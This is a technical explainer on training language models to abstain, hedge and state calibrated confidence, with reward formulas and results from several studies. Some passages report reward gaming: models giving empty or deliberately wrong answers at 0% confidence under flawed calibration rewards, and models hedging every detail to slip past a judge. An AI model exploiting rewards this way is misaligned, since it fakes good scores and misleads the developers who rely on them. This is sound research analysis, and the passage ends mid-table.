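"I don't know" is of limited use if the person asking could easily supply the missing fact. Suppose a problem is to find $x^2 + y$, where $x$ is a positive number satisfying $\cos(\arctan x) = x$. A helpful response would decline to answer and point out that $y$ is undefined. Liang and colleagues trained Abstain-R1 to do this. They first tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,600 examples written by DeepSeek-V3, then applied GRPO to Shi and colleagues' problems, about 30% of which are unanswerable.

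All responses in a valid format earn one point. The table gives the rest of the reward.

| Response | Answerable problem | Unanswerable problem |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | not possible |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know" with a wrong explanation | −1 | 0.3 |

A program can check the boxed "I don't know", but a missing definition can be described in many ways, so a small language model compares the explanation with a reference. This part of the reward therefore doesn't rely on exact matching.

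On answerable problems, this reward is harsher towards abstention than a plain checker, because refusing loses a point while a wrong guess loses nothing. Even a model with no chance of solving a problem gains by refusing only if it thinks the problem is more than 50% likely to be unanswerable, or more than about 77% likely if it can't explain why it is unanswerable. The model therefore risks a penalty if it says "I don't know" to mean anything other than that the question has no answer.

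Liang and colleagues tested the resulting model on Abstain-Test, a set of about 2,900 questions, mostly from AbstentionBench's datasets. The table includes versions of the model trained without part of the training method.

| Model | Refuses unanswerable | Refuses answerable | Accuracy on answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 9.4% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| The same model, with five examples in the prompt | 59.2% | 23.2% | 50.4% |
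| Trained without unanswerable problems | 4.4% | 0.5% | 67.5% |
| Trained without the penalty for refusing | 82.4% | 36.2% | 46.1% |
| Abstain-R1 | 68.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |

The original model refused answerable questions twice as often as unanswerable ones, so a refusal was evidence that the question was answerable. Abstain-R1 refused unanswerable questions more than three times as often as answerable ones. It also gave the right explanation on 55.1% of the unanswerable questions, up from 0.6%. However, most of the gain in refusals didn't require training. Adding five worked examples to the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, raised the original model's refusal rate from 9.4% to 59.2%.

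The version trained without unanswerable problems nearly stopped refusing either kind of question. This supports Shi and colleagues' main finding with a different algorithm and model, although the penalty for refusing discouraged refusals more strongly than a plain checker would have.

Liang and colleagues say that Abstain-R1 preserves performance on answerable questions, and it does beat the original model by 8.4 points. But it was 10.3 points less accurate than the version trained without unanswerable problems. Per hundred answerable questions, that version gave about 68 right answers and 32 wrong ones, while Abstain-R1 gave 57 right and 22 wrong and refused 20. The refusals therefore removed about as many right answers as wrong ones. This is better than refusing at random, which would have removed about twice as many right answers as wrong ones, but Abstain-R1 still declined many questions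 it could have answered.

### How often current models guess

Most of the models in these experiments are small or date from 2024 and early 2025. Figures for current models come from AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis launched with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. These questions have answers, so the test measures what a model does when it doesn't know a fact, which the experiments with unanswerable problems mostly don't show.

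The company's "hallucination rate" covers only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly. It is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer when it could have declined:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{abstentions}}$$

A model that always guesses has a rate of 100%, regardless of its accuracy. The share of all answers that are wrong is a different measure and is usually much lower.

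The October figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the November figures from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers, and each company names the levels its own way.

| Model | Effort setting | Published | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
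| GPT-6.2 Astra | max | November 2026 | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | max | November 2026 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | max | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | max | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | October 2026 | 4% |

Google had released the two Gemini models only to selected users when Artificial Analysis published these results.

Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly. Its 11% hallucination rate applies to the other 42%, so out of every 100 questions it answered about 5 wrong and declined about 37. Gemini 4 Argon answered 48 right and about 2 wrong, and declined about 50. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 on the company's index, which subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. That score and its hallucination rate imply about 65 right answers, 17 wrong ones and 17 abstentions per 100 questions.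 Compared with Carbon, Opus gave about 7 more right answers and 13 more wrong ones.

Leading models therefore differ greatly in how often they guess, and a model doesn't have to guess often to perform well. Carbon ranked first on Artificial Analysis's overall capabilities index in late October and had the second-lowest hallucination rate of any model tested at the time. Hallucination rates can also change quickly within one company. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at max effort, with no loss of accuracy.

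A low rate alone doesn't make a model useful, since a model that declines every question never gives a wrong answer. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, at 1%. The rates also depend on the questions. In October the company removed questions that had become too easy or were public, added new ones and corrected others. Argon's rate was 15% on the old set, according to Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and 4% on the new one, so the September and October figures aren't directly comparable.

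These figures don't explain why the models differ. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their full training recipes, so outsiders can't tell whether Gemini's low rates come from rewards for abstaining, unanswerable questions in the training data, preference tuning or something else. For the same reason, GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% isn't evidence that training against checkers made it guess. Finding the cause would require testing one model before and after each stage of training, as Kirichenko and colleagues could do with Tulu 3.

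## Hedging words and the separate effect of preference tuning

Most chat models go through preference tuning before they train against a checker. The reward model used in preference tuning scores the whole response, so a "probably" in the prose around the answer can raise or lower the score, but it doesn't affect the score from an exact-match checker.

### What a hedge costs in preference tuning

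Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, measured this penalty with an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They took questions about the capitals of various countries and had the model score answers that opened in different ways.

| Opening | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | "It's" | 4.03 |
| Confident wording | "I'm 100% certain it's" | 0.82 |
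| Hedged wording | "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | −1.86 |

Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of responses, so a larger gap in score means a higher predicted chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response. Under the standard logistic formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged wording corresponds to a 99.7% predicted chance that people prefer the plain version.

The people whose judgements trained the reward model had a much weaker preference against hedging. In the preference datasets, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, annotators chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. Some of that difference may come from the quality of the answers rather than their wording, because hedged answers are wrong more often. When Zhou and colleagues prompted nine chat models to express their certainty, 32% of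 the hedged answers were correct, compared with 53% of the confident ones.

They also compared successive OpenAI models from the GPT-3 family. The base model and the supervised-tuned version used hedges more often than confident wording, while the preference-tuned version did the opposite. The base and chat versions of LLaMA-2 differed in the same way.

Dropping a hedge makes people more likely to rely on an answer, even if nothing replaces the hedge. In a trivia game, 25 participants saw only the opening of each response and decided whether to rely on it or look up the answer. They relied on the response nearly 90% of the time whether the opening was confident or plain, but looked up the answer about 90% of the time when it was hedged.

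In later versions of the game, participants saw complete answers and learned whether each decision had been right. Some groups saw five misleading responses among the first 20 questions. In the later rounds, where the wording was accurate, participants made the right decision 86% of the time if the misleading responses had been confident errors and 98% of the time if they had been hedged correct answers.

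### Higher scores for higher stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, controlled for answer quality by comparing identical responses with high and low confidence scores. They took about 3,000 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a test for reward models, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each response. They chose high scores at random from 7 to 10 and low scores from 0 to 3.

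The reward model ArmoRM scored the high-confidence copy of a good response above the low-confidence copy in 2,884 cases and below it in 89. For bad responses, it scored the high-confidence copy higher in 2,598 cases and lower in 374. When the responses had no confidence lines, ArmoRM ranked the good response above the bad one in 92% of pairs. That fell to 41% when the good response had low confidence and the bad one had high confidence. A model trained with DPO, which can serve as a reward model, showed a weaker bias, scoring the high-confidence copy of a good response higher about 60% of the time.

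Leng and colleagues then used reward models to train Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B with PPO. In one version, the training prompts never asked for confidence. In another, a quarter of the single-turn prompts did, so the reward model could score the stated number. They report that the first version made calibration worse, but in their full results ECE fell in 13 of the 24 combinations of model, prompting style and dataset.

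Rising accuracy explains the mixed result. Average confidence, estimated as before by adding ECE to accuracy, rose in all 24 combinations. The table shows each model's mean across its combinations.

| Estimated average confidence | Before PPO | PPO without confidence prompts | PPO with confidence prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 93.6% | 94.7% | 99.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 95.4% | 96.4% | 96.9% |

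For Llama3-8B, most of the increase came only when the reward model's input included the stated confidence, which suggests that the reward model's bias caused it. For Mistral-7B, the extra increase was small. Neither model's stated confidence had much room to rise.

The same paper tests two repairs. One retrains the reward model on copies of responses with high and low confidence, so that it favours high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during PPO:

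$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the score of the response without its confidence line, $\bar r$ is a running average of such scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If a response scores one point above average, stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 and stating 10% subtracts 0.8. If it scores one point below average, these effects reverse.

On CommonsenseQA, where Llama3-8B answered without reasoning first, the second repair lowered ECE from 0.173 under ordinary PPO to 0.046, but AUROC barely changed (0.582 to 0.584). The model stated lower confidence overall but was no better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. The formula also doesn't reward honest probabilities. It is linear in $s$, so a model that expects to score even slightly above average gets the most reward by stating 100%.

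### Removing the hedge penalty from a reward model

Newer reward models still penalise hedges. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including the OpenAssistant model Zhou and colleagues used and one that led the RewardBench2 leaderboard. They began some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and others with "The answer is".

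In their view, an unbiased reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. All five models ranked direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy at choosing the correct answer dropped by an average of 22.6% when that answer was hedged. Where a model makes this mistake, preference tuning would reward a direct wrong answer over a hedged correct one.

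The repair changes the reward model's internal activations, the list of numbers from which it computes the score. Fein and colleagues average these activations over hedged answers and over direct answers, and subtract one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length 1, is a direction $\mathbf p$ that represents hedging. They then remove that direction from the activations $\mathbf h$ of every new response:

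$$\mathbf h_{\text{new}} = \mathbf h - (\mathbf p^\top \mathbf h)\,\mathbf p$$

The term in brackets measures how strongly the response points in the hedging direction. Subtracting it leaves the rest of the activations unchanged, so the method needs no retraining.

This reduced the penalty in all five models, and their average accuracy on RewardBench2 stayed at 70.1%. The models still scored direct answers higher than hedged ones when they could identify the correct answer, but scored the hedged ones higher when they couldn't.

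A similar repair for stated confidence was less reliable. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between the confidence label a reward model preferred and whether the model had picked the right answer. At full strength, the repair raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another.

They didn't use the repaired reward models to train a chat model, so the effect on a chat model's wording is unknown. No such repair can enable a reward model to detect whether "I'm not sure" is honest, because that depends on the chat model's knowledge and the reward model receives only the text. A reward model that has learned the capital of Mauritania will score the direct answer higher even when the chat model was guessing.

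### How much damage comes from the chat format

Researchers noticed the loss of calibration after preference tuning well before RLVR became common. The best-known early example is OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. The base model's token confidence was well calibrated, and later training made the calibration worse.

Evaluators usually test a base model on plain text, but people use a tuned model through a chat format, which has markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Part of the apparent damage could therefore come from the format. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* separates the effect of the format from the effect of tuning by also testing six instruction-tuned models without the chat format. The table gives the ECE of token probabilities on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

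| Model | Base | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Average of six | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

On average, tuning added 13.1 points to ECE, and the chat format added another 2.7, about a sixth of the total increase. The results differed greatly between models, though. In both Llama models, the total increase was much smaller, and the format accounted for about half of it.

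Models also rated an answer as more likely to be correct when it appeared in their own earlier message than when the same answer appeared in the user's message. The paper calls this "ownership bias". The difference averaged 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the question was put. The researchers inserted each of the four options in turn, so the models hadn't chosen these answers. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias. Moving an answer into the user's message before asking for confidence reduced overconfidence without any training.

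The instruction-tuned models in this study had gone through supervised tuning, preference tuning and, in some cases, reinforcement learning with checkers, so the 13.1 points reflect the combined effect of all that training. Nakkiran and colleagues' comparison of three Mistral-7B versions, described earlier, is better evidence that preference tuning in particular harms calibration, because calibration got worse at the DPO stage.

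### Why some designers penalise hedges

A reward that never penalised hedges could also be exploited when the grader is a language model. If a model has to describe a photo of a shop with a red awning, "the awning is orange" is an error, but "the awning is possibly orange or red" is hard to call false. The model could learn to avoid errors by hedging every detail, without getting better at identifying what is in the photo. For this reason, Salimi and colleagues preferred rewards for reasoning that a model couldn't easily raise by hedging or writing more.

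*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains a model to write detailed image captions and includes two defences. A judge model, Gemini 3 Pro, compares each caption with a reference caption, checks every difference against the image and counts the errors. Its instructions treat a hedge as an error if the image supports a definite claim. A separate formula then discounts the reward $R$ for captions with too many vague phrases:

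$$R \leftarrow R \cdot \exp\bigl(-c \cdot \max(0,\, n_{\text{amb}} - n_{\text{free}})\bigr)$$

Here $n_{\text{amb}}$ is the number of phrases such as "possibly", "might be" or "A or B", $n_{\text{free}}$ is an allowance that depends on the caption's length, and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. With an allowance of two and $c = 0.1$ (values chosen for illustration), a caption with five such phrases would keep 74% of its reward.

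The judge looks at the image, so it can accept a hedge about a blurred sign. The formula only counts phrases, so once a caption reaches the allowed number of hedges, it penalizes any further hedge equally, whether justified or evasive. Training against the formula therefore rewards a model for keeping its total number of hedges low, but not for using them where doubt is justified.

Exact-match training doesn't need a penalty for hedging, because a vague answer doesn't match the stored one. The case for penalising hedges therefore applies to judges and reward models, which can wrongly reward vague answers.

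### Does doubt in the reasoning reach the answer?

Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often express doubt before giving a definite answer to an unanswerable question. Models also express doubt in different words in their reasoning than in their final answers. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) looked for words that accompany voiced uncertainty in the reasoning of four models on maths problems. "Wait" appeared in 73.0% of cases, "maybe" in 32.9% and "perhaps" in 8.2%. Final answers rarely contain "wait", so counting that word in the reasoning doesn't measure how often the answer hedges.

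The word "wait" also does not always mean that the model is still deciding. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) locates the point in the reasoning where a model settles on its answer. In three models, sentences opening with words such as "wait" or "but" were about as common after that point as before it. Such words can still be informative over a whole response, and *SELFDOUBT* (2026) builds an uncertainty score from the balance between hedging and checking words in the reasoning.

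The final answer can contradict the reasoning. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes a user asking Qwen3-32B "Are you sure?" about a multiple-choice answer. The model worked through the problem again and concluded C, then answered D. The user was pressuring the model, so this case doesn't show how often the reasoning and the answer differ in ordinary use.

The best evidence of a connection is Yoon and colleagues' editing experiment, in which removing doubt from a model's reasoning raised the confidence it stated when asked. There seems to be no direct test of whether doubt in the reasoning also leads a model to write "probably" in an answer when nobody asks how confident it is.

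### Counting hedges before and after RLVR

The simplest test of whether RLVR erodes hedging would be to count the hedges in a model's final answers before and after RLVR, with no other training in between. No such count appears to have been published. The closest result is from Salimi and colleagues, who found that uncertainty markers in one model's reasoning barely changed when it was rewarded only for correctness.

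Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) report a much larger count in *Inherited, Not Invented*, but of the word "wait" in maths solutions. They examined 18 cases of reinforcement learning applied directly to base models that almost never used the word. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but "wait" stayed nearly absent in 17 of them.

In models that already used the word, the result depended on the training recipe. The table gives its frequency per 1,000 tokens.

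| Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B, reinforcement learning on the base model | 5.07 | 12.68 |
| MiMo-7B, reinforcement learning on the base model | 4.95 | 6.62 |
| OLMo-3 7B, reinforcement learning after supervised and preference tuning | 3.86 | 4.52 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GRPO after tuning on 512 solutions containing "wait" | 7.52 | 0 |

In the last case, the trained model didn't write "wait" once in about three million tokens. Before GRPO, nearly half of its responses ran past the length limit and so earned no reward, which could have discouraged the model from using a word associated with long reasoning. But "wait" also disappeared when Kou and colleagues raised the limit. A right-or-wrong reward can therefore eliminate such a word or more than double its use.

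A word can also become more informative as it becomes more frequent. Kou and colleagues gave the OLMo-3 models partial solutions, some with an arithmetic error inserted, and checked whether "wait" appeared in the next two sentences. Reinforcement learning on the base model raised the rate from 47.1% to 73.7% for solutions with an error and from 19.9% to 25.4% for correct ones. Because the increase was larger after errors, "wait" distinguished them from correct steps better than before.

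One experiment does show reinforcement learning removing a well-calibrated hedge, though the hedge was a divided bet and not a word. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), small models bet on whether a key or a hammer would work next, under a rule that occasionally changed. After the key failed once, the base models put 22% of the bet on the hammer, and after two failures they put 56%. The correct probabilities were 21% and 57%. Training on outcomes moved the bets to 10% and 77%, closer to the best decision but further from the true probabilities. The earlier 60/40 example shows the same kind of shift.

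### Why production models can't settle the cause

Commercial chat models usually go through both preference tuning and RLVR, so when one rarely hedges, it's hard to tell which reward is responsible. Comparing the model before and after its final training stage only partly separates the two effects, because that stage can only discourage hedges the model still writes. Suppose 20% of a base model's answers contain a hedge, preference tuning reduces this to 4%, and RLVR then reduces it to 3%. The drop after RLVR is only one percentage point, but the same training applied directly to the base model might have removed half of the hedges or none.

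Separating the effects of preference tuning and RLVR would take four versions of one base model: one left as it is, one with preference tuning, one with RLVR and one with both. Researchers would then count hedges separately in right and wrong final answers, since a fall in hedging is harmless if it happens only where the model is right. Companies rarely release all four versions. OLMo-3's developers come close by publishing the base model, a version with reinforcement learning alone and a version with all the stages. Kou and colleagues used these models to study the word "wait" in the reasoning, and researchers could also use them for the missing count of hedges in the answers.

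## Rewarding accurate statements of confidence

An exact-match checker gives an answer the same reward whether the model states 5% or 99% confidence in it. Developers can change this by giving a higher reward the more closely the stated confidence matches the checker's verdict. This produces honest confidence statements only if the average reward is highest when the model states its true chance of being right.

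### Scores that favour honest confidence

Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. One simple penalty is the absolute difference between the stated confidence $q$ and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average penalty is

$$0.7(1-q) + 0.3q = 0.7 - 0.4q$$

This is lowest at $q = 1$, so the model does best by claiming certainty. The Brier score squares the difference instead, and its average is

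$$0.7(1-q)^2 + 0.3q^2 = 0.21 + (q - 0.7)^2$$

Now the best report is 70%. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so the honest report has the best expected score whatever the true probability. The log score, which Bereket and Leskovec used as a reward, is also proper. Its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome.

| Stated confidence, true chance 70% | Absolute penalty | Squared penalty | Log penalty |
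|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

An honest confidence report still has an expected squared penalty of 0.21, because the answer itself is uncertain. In general this penalty is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of being right. It is zero when the answer is certainly right or certainly wrong, so if training rewards only the Brier score, a model can get a perfect result by giving nonsense answers with 0% confidence.

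Damani and colleagues saw this happen when they took a model already trained with RLVR and trained it further on the Brier score alone. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, so its accuracy, Brier score and ECE were all zero.

### Combining correctness and confidence

Their own method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), keeps the reward for a correct answer and subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence:

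$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the checker accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. At 90% confidence, the reward is 0.99 for a right answer and −0.81 for a wrong one. At 10% confidence, it is 0.19 for a right answer and −0.01 for a wrong one.

If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

$$p - \bigl[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\bigr] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The second term is zero only when $q = p$, so the honest report is best and earns $p^2$. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36, one with a 50% chance earns 0.25, and a deliberately wrong answer earns 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the model earns the most by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true chance of being right.

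The theorem describes the best possible behaviour under this reward. It doesn't guarantee that training produces that behaviour, or that a model's estimates of how likely it is to be right stay accurate on new subjects.

### When a deliberately wrong answer pays

The log score is proper too, but it can't replace the Brier score in this formula. With honest confidence, the average reward becomes

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

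| True chance of being right | Reward with Brier score | Reward with log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |

A model whose best answer has a 50% chance of being right would score −0.19 on average by giving that answer and stating 50% confidence, but it could score 0 by stating 0% confidence in an answer that is certain to be wrong.

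Damani and colleagues built a small task to test this. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw, but it could also output −1, an invalid answer. With the Brier score in the reward, it made valid predictions and was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. With the log score, it answered −1 with 0% confidence almost every time, which gave it a perfect ECE despite zero accuracy.

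On HotpotQA, however, the log version didn't collapse. It reached 59.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.07, slightly worse than the Brier version on both. The test questions came with all the paragraphs needed to answer them, so giving up would rarely have led to a higher reward.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards have this loophole. They consider any pair of functions, where $f(q)$ is the reward for a right answer at stated confidence $q$ and $g(q)$ the reward for a wrong one. The honest report can be best only if

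$$p f'(p) + (1-p)\,g'(p) = 0$$

The average reward for honest reports then changes with $p$ at the rate $f(p) - g(p)$. A higher chance of being right therefore never lowers the average reward if, at every confidence level, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. In a sensible scheme $f$ rises with confidence and $g$ falls, so only the lowest confidence needs checking. RLCR meets the condition with no margin, because both rewards are 0 at $q = 0$. If the Brier penalty counts double, a right answer at 0% confidence earns −1 and a wrong one 0. The average reward for honest reports is then $2p^2 - p$, which is negative when $p$ is between 0 and 50%.

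They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with these rewards. The first three columns of the table show accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with two source texts removed at random, and the last shows accuracy on the complete version.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard | Complete HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 65.7% |
| Correctness and Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 65.0% |
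| Correctness and double Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
| Correctness and log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 64.7% |

With the two flawed rewards, the model gave up more often on harder questions, sometimes answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence. Both rewards drove accuracy to nearly zero on DeepMath, a set of difficult maths problems, but did little harm on complete HotpotQA, which matches Damani and colleagues' result. A developer could test a flawed reward on one dataset, find no problem, and then see it fail on another. Giving the log term a weight of about 0.19 closes the loophole except at the very lowest confidence levels, and accuracy then stayed close to that of the correctness-only model.

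### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues asked the model for its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence level, in that order. They left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a step that can cause overconfidence even with a proper scoring rule.

The table compares RLCR with plain RLVR and with an alternative that takes more compute, in which a second 7-billion-parameter model reads the RLVR model's solution and predicts whether it is right. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE.

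| Trained on | Tested on | RLVR | RLVR with second model | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0%, 0.37 | 63.0%, 0.07 | 62.1%, 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.9%, 0.46 | 53.9%, 0.24 | 56.2%, 0.21 |
| Maths | Three maths datasets | 72.9%, 0.26 | 72.9%, 0.10 | 72.7%, 0.10 |
| Maths | Five other datasets | 52.5%, 0.49 | 52.5%, 0.33 | 50.9%, 0.25 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration while changing accuracy by at most 2.3 points. Its confidence also became informative, with an AUROC of 0.69 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.50 for the RLVR model. On unfamiliar datasets, the HotpotQA-trained model had a calibration error (ECE) of 0.21, about half the base model's 0.40. On maths, though, the second model was better at separating right from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.78 against RLCR's 0.67.

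Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues told the HotpotQA-trained RLCR model to skip its uncertainty analysis, ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 on HotpotQA and from 0.21 to 0.26 elsewhere. The plain RLVR model was far worse calibrated, even with the prompted analysis described earlier. Skipping the analysis also cut the average HotpotQA response from 249 tokens to 113. The RLCR model had practised the analysis during training, so this test doesn't show how well RLCR would work without that practice.

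On maths, the analyses remained generic and rarely referred to particular steps of the solution. To improve them, the researchers added a supervised warm-up on 500 analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. After the warm-up and RLCR, AUROC on maths rose from 0.67 to 0.78, and ECE on the five other datasets fell from 0.25 to 0.18. But accuracy on those datasets dropped from 50.9% to 43.8%.

When the researchers read the model's responses, they found that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning but then put a seemingly random number in the answer field. They had first suspected that it had forgotten part of what it knew, but maths training had apparently taught it that answers are numbers. Adding one line to the prompt, telling it not to do this, restored accuracy to 49.8%. ECE rose slightly to 0.21, which reversed some of the calibration gain.

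### The overconfidence that remains

An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks is still large. Damani and colleagues also sampled several responses to the same question and added up the confidence given to each different answer. Only one answer can be right, so the total shouldn't exceed 100%. With RLCR, it stayed close to 100% on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar datasets it was often higher, though less so than with plain RLVR. The benefit also depends on the model. For OLMo-2, ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.38 with RLVR to 0.09 with RLCR, but for Qwen3-8B it fell only from 0.36 to 0.23.

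A developer who worries more about overconfidence can choose a proper score that penalizes it more heavily. RLCR penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence equally. If the true chance of being right is 70%, stating either 90% or 50% lowers the average reward by 0.04 compared with stating 70%. Tan and colleagues tested a reward that gives $q$ for a right answer and $q + \ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, where $q$ is the stated confidence. Under this reward, stating 90% lowers the average by 0.13 and stating 50% lowers it by 0.05, so stating the true 70% still earns the most.

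In a comparison of eight rewards across three models and several datasets, models generally became less overconfident as the reward punished overconfidence more heavily. One exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where badly formatted responses distorted the results.

However, the harshest of these rewards also reduced accuracy on DeepMath. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 33% on the easy problems under this reward, compared with 53% under a correctness-only reward. Accuracy fell even though the harshest reward has no loophole that favours wrong answers, so a sound incentive doesn't ensure that training will go well.

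### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Ma and colleagues argue that combining the two goals in one reward causes a more general problem. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in half of its responses and is right in 60% of those, and states 70% confidence in the other half and is right in 30% of those. Its average confidence is 80%, but its accuracy is 45%. Training should make the 90% responses more common to raise accuracy, but it should make the 70% responses more common to lower average confidence.

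Their proposition generalises this example. It assumes that the model is overconfident on average and that correct responses tend to carry higher confidence than wrong ones. The training step that raises accuracy and the step that reduces calibration error then have a negative inner product, meaning that they partly oppose each other:

$$\langle \nabla J_{\text{acc}}, \nabla J_{\text{cal}} \rangle = -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\text{Cov}(R, \phi)$$

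Here $R$ is the correctness of a response, $\phi$ its confidence, $c$ the average confidence and $\ell$ the calibration loss. The inner product measures steps by how much they change the model's output probabilities. In an overconfident model, $\partial\ell/\partial c$ is positive, because raising confidence makes calibration worse.

This is compatible with the RLCR theorem, because the theorem is about which behaviour earns the most reward and the proposition is about individual steps towards it. In the example, the model could fix its calibration without lowering accuracy by keeping its answers and writing 60% where it used to write 90%, and 30% where it used to write 70%. Even when a step that improves accuracy and a step that improves calibration partly oppose each other, a third step can improve both, unless the first two point in exactly opposite directions.

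The proof has a weakness as well. It treats accuracy as a fixed target for average confidence, although training changes accuracy. If the 90% responses in the example grow from 50% to 60% of the total, average confidence rises from 80% to 82%, but accuracy rises from 45% to 48%. The gap shrinks from 35 points to 34, so the step that improves accuracy also improves calibration. If the calibration loss is the squared gap and accuracy can vary, the inner product becomes

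$$2(c - a)\bigl[\text{Var}(R) - \text{Cov}(R, \phi)\bigr]$$

where $a$ is accuracy. For an overconfident model this is never negative, because average confidence can't differ between right and wrong responses by more than 100 points. The conflict therefore depends on holding the target fixed.

RLCR doesn't use such a target, since it compares each response's confidence with that response's own outcome. Its effect on accuracy follows from the difference between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer at the same confidence:

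$$\bigl[1-(1-q)^2\bigr] - \bigl[-q^2\bigr] = 2q$$

Under plain RLVR, a right answer always earns 1 point more than a wrong one. Under RLCR, it earns 1.8 points more if the model states 90% confidence, and 0.2 more if it states 10%. RLCR therefore pushes an overconfident model towards right answers more strongly than RLVR does, but the push becomes much weaker on hard problems once the model has learned to state low confidence on them. This could reduce accuracy on hard maths, though no experiment has isolated the effect.

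### Separate rewards for the answer and the number

Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimisation), splits each response in two. The reasoning and answer receive an advantage based only on correctness, and the confidence statement receives its own advantage. The confidence reward is

$$R_c = -|q - t|, \qquad t = \tfrac12 y + \tfrac12 \bar y$$

where $\bar y$ is the share of right answers in the group of rollouts. If six of eight rollouts are right, the target $t$ is 87.5% for the right ones and 37.5% for the wrong ones. Using the group average makes the target less noisy than a single outcome, while $y$ still teaches the model to distinguish right responses from wrong ones.

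But this is an absolute penalty, and Tan and colleagues point out that it isn't proper. Suppose six of the model's eight responses are right, but it can't tell which. If it states the honest 75%, its average penalty is 0.19. If it states 87.5%, the average penalty falls to 0.125. DCPO therefore rewards some overconfidence on questions the model usually gets right and some underconfidence on questions it usually gets wrong.

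Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) separately compared these methods in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*. Both papers trained Qwen3-8B. Each cell gives accuracy, then the ECE of stated confidence.

| Method | Ma and colleagues, five maths tests | Fan and colleagues, seven maths tests | Fan and colleagues, four code tests |
|---|---|---|---|
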